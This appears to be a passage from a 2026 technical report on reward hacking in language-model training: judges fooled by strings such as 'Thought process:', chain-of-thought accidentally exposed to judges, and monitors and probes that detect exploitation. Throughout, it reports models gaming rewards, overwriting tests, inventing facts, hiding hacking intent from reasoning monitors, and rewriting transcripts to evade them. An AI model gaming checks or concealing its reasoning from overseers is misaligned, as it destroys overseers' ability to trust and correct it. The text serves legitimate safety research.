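Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested in training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's later performance (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of verdicts that were right for a sound reason correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). The second result comes from only about seven judges. They then trained judges to give sound reasons, and the best of these raised the policy's average score from 53.9 to 61.7. All of that gain came from three conversational benchmarks, which language models grade. On the five benchmarks for mathematics, science,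 programming and exact instruction-following, the policy ended slightly below its starting score. Given the Arena-Hard result, high scores from a language model are weak evidence that a judge has become harder to exploit.

In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a larger reward model worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to get higher scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and accuracy on competition mathematics was about 3% higher. Here too, a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not always produce a better policy, and how vulnerable the reward model was to exploitation mattered more.

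In the school mathematics runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, by contrast, a judge's AUC before training did predict how deeply the policy would exploit it. The AUC was measured on the policies' own answers, checked against a key, and the judges ranged from poor to good. Most of the trained judges that Liu and colleagues compared scored within a few points of each other, too close for the differences to predict much. Even in the mathematics runs, the same policy exploited two judges at different speeds and to different extents, though both had an AUC of 0.70 for that policy. It overcame 30% of the first judge's remaining resistance after about 18 steps and 30% of the second's after about 34. By the end, it had overcome 98% of the first's and 80% of the second's.

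## Letting the judge read the model's reasoning

In the debate experiments, the judge read each solution but not the hidden reasoning behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep reasoning from the judges they use in training, although showing it to the judge is the obvious remedy and takes little more than a longer prompt. In 2026, each company found that some of its judges had been reading the reasoning by accident, and disclosed this as an error.

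### What the reasoning could add

A judge that reads the model's reasoning can distinguish cases that look identical in the final answer. For example, when a coding assistant reports that all tests pass, the judge might find "the tests are slow, so I'll assume they pass" in the assistant's reasoning. The judge could also catch a guess presented as a finding, or a quotation that the policy made up because it couldn't find a real one.

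Reading the reasoning helps the judge only if the policy writes down what the judge needs to know. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete picture, and cites studies in which models left out important unflattering information. It defends the weaker claim that if the text doesn't discuss something, the model probably didn't use the text to think it through. The model would have had to do that thinking within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, which limits how elaborate the thinking could be. Anthropic also found that the model's performance on mathematics problems did not suffer when its reasoning was replaced with a paraphrase, so the model was not storing hidden information in the exact wording.

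Some parts of a reasoning trace are therefore more dependable than others. The policy has to write out a long derivation to reach the answer, but it can drop a remark like "I'm guessing here" without affecting the answer. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a similar distinction. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) argues that training on reasoning mostly changes what a model tends to write down, and has less effect on what it can work out without writing. Admissions of guessing and fabrication would be the most useful to a judge of truthfulness, but they are also the easiest to leave out.

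### Evidence that the policy writes itself

Training can change the reasoning the judge reads, because the policy writes it, whereas a source passage or an answer key stays the same. If the judge marks down answers when the reasoning shows that the policy guessed, the policy can raise its score either by working the problem out or by leaving out any mention of guessing, and only the second is possible on questions beyond its ability.

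OpenAI found in 2025 that when training puts enough pressure on a model's reasoning, the model learns to hide its intent there and still exploits the reward, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Google has since reported a similar effect in the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which the reward put direct pressure on the policy's thoughts. Features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the thoughts became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the policy carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

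Suppose that the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, and that there were 100 at the start. The policy would then have mentioned about 89 of them and left 11 silent. By the end there would be 126 hacks, 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Counting only the admitted hacks would show a 10% fall, even though the total rose and silent hacks quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the judge the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the thoughts caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the pressure also caused the extra hacking, because the passage Cheng quotes compares only what the two policies wrote about hacking.

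Anthropic saw something similar when it tested the monitors that look for reward hacking in its training data. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks so that the monitors would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt per transcript, the model never got a hack below the level that Anthropic treats as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded on about 40% of the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't train against these monitors, so it calls the second test unrealistically adversarial. A policy trained against a judge that reads its reasoning would get many more than 50 attempts, but it would receive only a score after each one.

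When a judge scores a model's hidden reasoning, that reasoning in effect becomes part of the visible answer. In the school mathematics experiments, the policies learned to exploit judges that read their working. Those judges had little or no space to check the working, so a stronger judge with access to the reasoning might do better, at least for a while.

Developers have another reason for caution, beyond the accuracy of individual answers. They read reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating, hiding something or planning harm, and a judge that rewards clean reasoning can make that evidence unreliable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes monitorability, the degree to which people can identify aspects of a model's actions such as whether it will cause harm, as a core pillar of the company's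 safety arguments. OpenAI has so far relied partly on reasoning text for monitorability.

### Two companies find that their judges had been reading

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI referred to its ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to reasoning. It also promised to report how well its models can control what their reasoning contains, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

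A month later Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which count as reward models in this report. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

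OpenAI followed in May. It had built a system that automatically detects when a judge receives the reasoning, run it over past training, and found several affected models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that 1.5% of trajectories were affected for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

In August Anthropic revised its figures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new estimates from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

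| Model | First disclosure | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affected, no separate share | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | – |

Redwood Research's review applies the 8% to all three Claude models in the April disclosure, but the August estimate for Opus 4.6 is forty times smaller. The share for Mythos Preview fell, possibly because the August figure counts only exposed episodes that Anthropic later trained on. The problem was wider overall, though, because it continued in four later models. Anthropic conceded that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were closed. According to a news report on Webull, the company describes the 2.7% as a lower bound and aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new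 controls.

The two companies reached different conclusions about the harm. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It had one worrying result from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. By August, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, so comparing the models can't separate the effect of the exposure from that of greater capability. OpenAI concluded that its exposure probably had no substantial effects.

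### What OpenAI's tests could detect

OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. It compared the scores that the affected judges gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, which stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is heavily used.

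OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, whose reviewer mostly agreed with the conclusion. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too small for the tests to detect. Two judges that can't see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of outputs if their prompts differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed the verdict on another 1%, the comparison could miss it.

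A pressure that small can still add up in a very long training run. The review supposes, for illustration, that the whole run contained ten trillion tokens. If reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected 1.5%, the amount of training in which it mattered would be

$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

tokens. The reviewer thinks that this may exceed the training in almost all published research on how fast monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

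In the review's hypothetical case, the policy mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the judge lowers the scores of only those. They make up about 15 in every million trajectories (the review's printed figure is ten times too high). Over the training run, the policy stops mentioning the goal, but the rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score does not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed something like this.

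OpenAI also ran experiments on how much scoring it takes to change reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any released model had, and the measured properties of the reasoning did not change substantially. One of these properties was how confident the reasoning sounded, which is the closest any of this work comes to addressing truthfulness. The reviewer found the experiments compelling for the properties they covered, but rare remarks may respond to pressure at a different rate. An occasional "I'll make up a source" is also a rare remark, and OpenAI's overall score could miss its disappearance for the same reason.

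The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added information to its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but the reviewer says the post still would not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

### Catching the error earlier

Redwood Research criticized Anthropic more harshly because the April disclosure was not the first. Anthropic had exposed Opus 4's reasoning to its judges when the company's priorities on this were apparently unclear. A separate error then exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes, under 0.01%, near the end of training Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process at that point, and that companies that can't reliably carry out a simple plan now won't be able to when AI systems do most of the development work.

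The critics suggest that someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

The same audit has a 78% chance of catching OpenAI's leak, which affected 1.5% of episodes, and about an 18% chance of catching the 0.2% now estimated for Opus 4.6. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is 1%. Small leaks need an automatic test, and the critics propose a simple one. It alters the reasoning in a finished episode, leaves everything else unchanged, and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the judge is using the reasoning. The critics guess that a process that caught most faulty training environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

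They also grant that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so the company had put more effort into other things, and they praise OpenAI for seemingly having kept its own models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI, which had apparently not known of the problem before its scan, made its disclosure soon afterwards. This suggests that outsiders can tell little from a model's behaviour about whether its reasoning has been under such pressure.

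### Scoring part of the output

In 2025, DeepSeek published a compromise that it used to train its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. In the final stage of training, the helpfulness judge scored only the summary that the user reads, to interfere less with the reasoning. The harmlessness judge scored the whole output, including the reasoning.

This arrangement does very little for truthfulness. A judge that rates usefulness still can't see that the policy guessed. The harmlessness judge does see the reasoning, but it checks for dangerous content, and the policy can satisfy it by keeping such content out of the text. Anthropic says that some early Claude models had a comparable incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning, and that each later generation learned at first from transcripts of earlier ones. It lists this as the main indirect influence it knows of on how Mythos Preview's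 reasoning looks, apart from the accident.

Developers can also read the reasoning without turning it into a reward. Anthropic monitors training episodes, and when the monitors find a reward hack, it looks for and repairs the faulty reward or environment that made the hack possible. The policy then no longer gets rewarded for cheating, whereas a direct penalty on suspicious reasoning would have taught it to write less suspiciously. This still creates some selection pressure, since what the monitors find influences later training, but the pressure is much weaker, and a person has to understand the cause of the hack before training changes.

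Such monitoring is poorly suited to catching confident errors. Anthropic's monitors caught about 90% of the reward hacks in a test set often enough to rate them as severe. One hack they did not detect reliably was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the judge accepted it. A monitor can find a plan to tamper with a test if the policy writes it down, but when the policy has simply settled on a wrong answer, its reasoning may contain nothing suspicious, and a reader has to know the subject to see the mistake.

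Anthropic made another exception to its rule when it used filters with access to the reasoning to select some of the previous models' transcripts for training Mythos Preview. These filters can't reward the new policy for satisfying them, but the policy does learn to imitate the transcripts that passed.

### Training on answers alone

Hiding the reasoning from the judge doesn't fully protect it. Let $z$ be the hidden reasoning and $y$ the visible answer, and let the reward $r$ depend only on the question $x$ and on $y$. The basic reinforcement learning update, which PPO and GRPO refine, follows

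$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big)\right].$$

The first term makes the reasoning that led to a well-scored answer more probable, even though the judge never read it. The second term makes well-scored answers more probable given the reasoning. If reasoning that includes "I can't find this in the passage" usually leads to a cautious answer, and the judge prefers confident ones, the first term makes that doubt rarer in the reasoning. A developer can't simply delete this term, because the policy also learns through it to reason its way to correct answers.

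A judge that sees only the answer puts less pressure on the model's reasoning than one that reads everything. A policy loses no reward for writing down its doubts and then answering confidently, so the doubts can remain in its reasoning. Google's comparison run is consistent with this, since mentions of hacking held steady once the thoughts were hidden from the judge. But the run was small and measured only one kind of remark.

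Habits can also spread from the answer to the reasoning because the same network writes both. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally produces text resembling its private reasoning in the part that users see. Judges score that text, so the model may learn to make all its reasoning more user-friendly, even the reasoning that judges never see. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research believes that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do. He guesses that this spillover is a large part of the reason and that the accidental exposure mattered less. The review of OpenAI's evidence considers spillover, and training on the outputs of earlier models, at least as plausible a threat as the small amount of accidental scoring. Neither Greenblatt nor the review measures the size of the effect.

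More recent results suggest that the trend is unfavourable even without accidents. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request. Lower prediction error in the base model and some architectural changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning. They treat both abilities as imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model available in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.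 It also reported that Mythos 5 did not always write down its reasoning about being graded.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have changed only the judge's access to hidden reasoning and measured whether the policy's answers became more truthful. Google's two runs come closest, but they measured reward hacking and how openly the policy mentioned it. The company disclosures are about whether people can still monitor the models, and they contain no accuracy figures for the affected tasks.

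A straightforward experiment would train two copies of one policy on the same questions with the same judge, which would read the reasoning in one run and only the visible answer in the other. Gold labels would give the accuracy and the false-positive rate at each checkpoint. A separate reader, whose verdicts never entered the reward, would count how often the reasoning behind wrong answers included an admission of guessing or making something up. The runs would have to be long. Early on, the judge with access to the reasoning would probably reject more wrong answers because the policy would still be expressing uncertainty there, so stopping at that point could overstate the benefit of giving the judge access.

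## Predicting and detecting exploitation of a judge

Experimenters discovered most of the exploits described so far by examining a policy that had already learned them. A developer would rather know before training which of a judge's errors the policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted this from two measurements taken before training. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of their main runs, and they correctly predicted the first exploit in each. Some of the exploits they studied came from a run that had collapsed by accident the year before.

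### A judge fooled by "Thought process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7B Qwen policy whose outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a 72B Qwen model, accepted about 90% of these outputs. It was given the question and the correct answer, so it only had to detect that the output contained no answer.

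The team then tried ten such strings on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The strings included a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in four languages. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time, the 72B Qwen judge 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. An ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness, because on normal answers the 72B judge's agreement with human graders was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

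When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the output and the correct answer, the 72B judge's false-positive rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics problems. They suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare their own result, instead of the policy's output, with the correct answer, which a judge can't do without the question. Solving the problem first helped the judges in Zhou's experiments, but those judges weren't given the correct answer.

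Withholding the question helps less on open-ended reasoning questions, where the rate fell only from 62% to 50% and a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. The wording of the prompt also matters. A 7B Qwen judge without the question accepted "Thought process:" on 12% of the harder mathematics problems. When Lyu and colleagues withheld the question from the same model, using a different prompt and different problems, it accepted the string on 86% of them.

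Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them had appeared in its training data, and it still agreed with human graders on normal answers. However, this test used a fixed list of strings, and a policy in training can produce others.

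### Which error a policy finds first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. A string that fools the judge every time does no harm if the policy never writes it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. Their policy wrote 256 outputs per training step, so the *exposure* of an exploit is

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR},$$

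where propensity is the share of the untrained policy's outputs that contain the exploit. The result is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. In one run, 2.13% of outputs were a bare claim that an advanced algorithm had found the correct answer, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. Its exposure was 3.3. A different claim of correctness fooled the judge 90% of the time, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of outputs, which gives an exposure of 1.4. The prediction was that the policy would exploit the first claim before the second, and it did.

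The policy was a 1.5B Qwen model answering mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the judges had the correct answers. The researchers studied 14 families of strings, including stray punctuation, gibberish, instructions to the grader and claims of being correct. To measure each judge's false-positive rate, they submitted one string from each family as the answer to 471 problems. They measured propensity from 4,000 policy outputs. Neither step needs gold labels, because the strings are never correct answers. The researchers used a hidden checker with gold labels only to confirm exploitation during training.

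Without intervention, the policy almost never wrote such strings. Only 19 of about 175,000 outputs contained one, and no exploitation occurred in the three control runs. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy before GRPO on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with strings from each family replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. Each judge had three runs per set of questions, and the percentages rotated so that every family received each one once. A string's false-positive rate with a given judge stayed the same across the three runs while the policy's propensity to write it changed, so the researchers could separate the two effects.

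Answers from the 14 families replaced about a quarter of the original fine-tuning answers, far more than anyone would expect in practice. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two families, in 3% to 3.8% of the answers, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In another four runs, they repeated earlier ones but added a rule that blocked one family.

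| Runs with exploitation | First exploit named by exposure | By false-positive rate alone | By propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 of 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two families planted | 6 of 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One family blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The main runs included three judges that the researchers had held back to test the rule. In all five of these judges' runs where exploitation occurred, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would come first. With the other judges, no exploit had taken hold at an exposure below 1.92. A threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the held-back judges' nine runs.

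A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's own answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard questions. The model that judge was fine-tuned from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one run.

Blocking a single exploit gains little time. In two of the runs with a blocked family, the rule rejected the exploit that had originally appeared first, and the policy found another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the original. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second exploit took hold later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first every time. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

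The larger limitation is that a developer has to think of an exploit before testing for it. No list of known strings would have included the invented usage rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b. With a reference-free judge, the most dangerous exploits may be ordinary wrong answers, which the policy already writes in large numbers. Measuring how often the judge accepts these answers requires gold labels, as in Zhou's hidden-anchor audit.

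### Why hard questions teach exploits fastest

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs in which the two runs differed only in question difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard questions but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The way GRPO calculates advantages explains much of this difference.

If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

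$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard question and the judge accepts only one, which is an exploit. Then $q = 1/8$ and the exploit's advantage is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. If the judge also accepts six honest answers, $q = 7/8$ and the same exploit gets only $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$, a seventh as much. (The training software in this experiment uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 2.47 and 0.35, but the ratio is the same.)

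Exploits also fail sometimes, and failure costs more on easy questions. A rejected answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, which is −0.38 if the judge accepts one of the other seven answers and −2.65 if it accepts all seven. Averaged over success and failure, an exploit's expected advantage is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

An exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers to the same questions. For example, an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an expected advantage of +1.0 on hard questions, where the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers early in training. On easy questions, where they accepted about 65%, its expected advantage is −0.1, so training slightly discourages it.

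### What spreads to new questions

A policy can learn an exploit on its training questions without using it on others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained 7B and 8B models to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point. Most of the judges had no reference answer.

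When a policy learned individual wrong answers that its judge accepted, the exploitation mostly didn't transfer to new questions, since a wrong date learned for one question is no use on another. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones.

Changes in the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When the judge favoured long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This may explain why the fake judge's comments in the DeepMind experiments also carried over so well, since a policy can add them to any solution.

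A judge's mistaken rejections can also affect answers to questions outside the training set, if they concentrate on one kind of question. Before training, the Llama policy could correctly name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, that were not among its training questions. The 750 training questions included 12 about other former states that it answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy answered "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions. With "I don't know" blocked, it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

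To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand, using a grader that was about as lenient overall as an answer key. The policy refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. This counts as judge exploitation because the policy earns half a point by refusing when a correct answer would earn nothing. An audit that checks only for false positives would miss it, and it wouldn't show up in the policy's overall accuracy or refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges made similar errors about former states.

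A developer can check for this problem before training, without gold labels. The untrained policy answers each question 32 times, and the judge scores the answers on which nearly all the attempts agree. If the judge rejects most of these answers for one kind of question, the policy will probably learn to refuse questions of that kind. The check uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, so it can mislead where the policy gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

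Yue and Vance also replaced the judge with the policy's own majority answer, provided that at least 20 of the 32 attempts agreed on it. The resulting policies scored on average within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of those trained with an answer key, and refused to answer for only about a tenth of the capitals they had known. Majority voting led to collapse in the run where the policy came to answer "1" to everything, but here the votes came from the untrained policy and stayed fixed. Choosing how many attempts must agree still requires a small labelled sample. On one of six combinations of policy and question set, the policy was overconfident and scored 3.4 points lower than the one trained with an answer key.

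### Planting a flaw in a rubric judge

On open-ended tasks, it is hard to tell when exploitation began. Developers often train on these tasks with a judge that scores each output against a rubric, and there is no answer key to show when the scores stop reflecting quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting a known flaw in the reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus whenever its output had a chosen feature, which was either particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise.

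The policy was trained with each flaw on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The training score then kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The ordinary score also comes from a model rather than from gold labels.

When exploitation began depended on how the feature was related to answer quality early in training. Blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers to health questions, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and exploitation began only at step 460 on the health questions and step 478 on the general instructions. A feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common as the policy improves, even without the bonus. The fixed format spread slowest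 once exploitation had begun, probably because it was hard to write. When prompted for it directly, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted flaw raised it to 47.4. As with the invented usage rules, the problem did not show up on a benchmark graded by a model. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction dataset scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a flaw.

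Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, counts how often it appears, and searches for the step where it began to spread. The agent sees the prompts, outputs, rubrics and training scores, but not the ordinary score or any gold labels. It detected exploitation in all six runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A single self-praising answer may look normal, and the habit becomes obvious only when compared with earlier outputs. The comparison covered only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The Matthews coefficient from the debate experiments can also reveal a failing judge during training, but calculating it requires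 gold labels.

### How much a monitor catches

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors for detecting exploitation during training. They used three tasks, again with Qwen3-4B as the policy. In programming, the reward came from running tests, and the policy could pass by overwriting the test function. In medical advice, a model judge gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In writing short biographies, the number of facts counted twice as much as their accuracy, so the policy could raise its reward by making facts up.

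Some monitors were language models that read the prompt and the output, and others were probes of the policy's activations. The table gives the share of exploits that each monitor flagged before any policy had trained against it, and the share of other outputs that it flagged by mistake.

| Task | Monitor | Exploits flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 5% |
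| Programming | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11% |
| Programming | Qwen3 235B | 67% | 4% |
| Programming | Probe | 51% | 10% |
| Medical advice | Qwen3 235B | 14% | 3% |
| Medical advice | Probe | 18% | 10% |
| Medical advice | Probe, lower threshold | 75% | 48% |
| Biographies | Qwen3 235B | 29% | 25% |
| Biographies | Probe | 62% | 27% |

The Qwen monitor did little better than chance on biographies because an invented date looks like a real one, and the monitor had no encyclopedia entry to check it against. In coding tasks, by contrast, the monitor can see an overwritten test in the code.

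Even a monitor with a good detection rate raises mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. If 1% of programs are exploits, the Qwen monitor correctly flags about 67 in every 10,000 programs and wrongly flags about 350, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. Once half of the programs are exploits, 95% of its alarms are correct, but by then the policy has learned the exploit.

These monitors need some labelled data. The language models' instructions didn't mention the loophole, but Wong and colleagues used labelled examples from the same task to set the score at which a monitor raises an alarm. The probes in the table were trained on labelled examples of deception, flattery or invented facts from other tasks. A probe for programming, trained on labelled exploits from earlier runs of the same task, flagged 92% of exploits. It did much better than the probe that Wen and colleagues built from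 generic questions, but a developer can train this kind of probe only after a policy has found the exploit.

### What to do with an alarm

The obvious response is to penalise flagged outputs. In the programming task, a correct program earned 3.5 points, a wrong one that at least compiled earned 0.5, and a successful exploit earned the full 3.5. A flagged output lost 3. Let $r$ be the share of exploits that the monitor flags, $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags, and $a$ the share of honest attempts that are correct. If honest programs always compile and exploits always work, an exploit earns $3.5 - 3r$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3a - 3f$. Honest work therefore pays more when

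$$r - f > 1 - a.$$

To deter exploitation, the monitor's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate has to exceed the policy's failure rate. When exploitation broke out, the policy was solving about 35% of the problems, so the difference had to exceed 65 points. With Qwen3 235B as the monitor, it was about 64. Easier problems lower the requirement, and Wong and colleagues found that they reduced exploitation. Without any monitor, the policy learned the exploit in every run on the hardest problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest.

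With the basic penalties, most programming runs still ended in exploitation. Policies learned to get past the monitors, so detection rates measured before training overstated how well the monitors would work during training. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had nearly the same detection rates as Qwen3 235B before training, yet policies trained with GLM as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. Increasing the penalty suppressed more exploitation, but at the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended up producing mostly wrong answers.

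A milder response is to drop flagged outputs from the update. The policy then loses nothing for a flagged exploit and still gets full reward for those the monitor misses. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, this lowers an exploit's exposure without making it unprofitable. A monitor that catches two thirds of exploits would cut exposure to a third, which might only delay the outbreak. In the programming runs, dropping outputs did not prevent exploitation, and with language-model monitors it did no better than penalties.

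Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements for the other two tasks. They lowered the alarm threshold, accepting more false alarms, and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. They also used a stronger model for the language-model monitor, and with the probe they dropped flagged outputs instead of penalising them. In medical advice, both kinds of monitor reduced agreement with wrong guesses by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of policies trained without the loophole. In biographies, the language-model monitor reduced exploitation by 86 points and the probe by only 9.

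The monitor also made the biographies more truthful. Before training, a Wikipedia entry supported 23% of the policy's claims on average. Training without a monitor lowered that to 11%, and the best monitor raised it to 32%. When the researchers instead gave accuracy and detail equal weight in the reward, without a monitor, the figure reached 49%.
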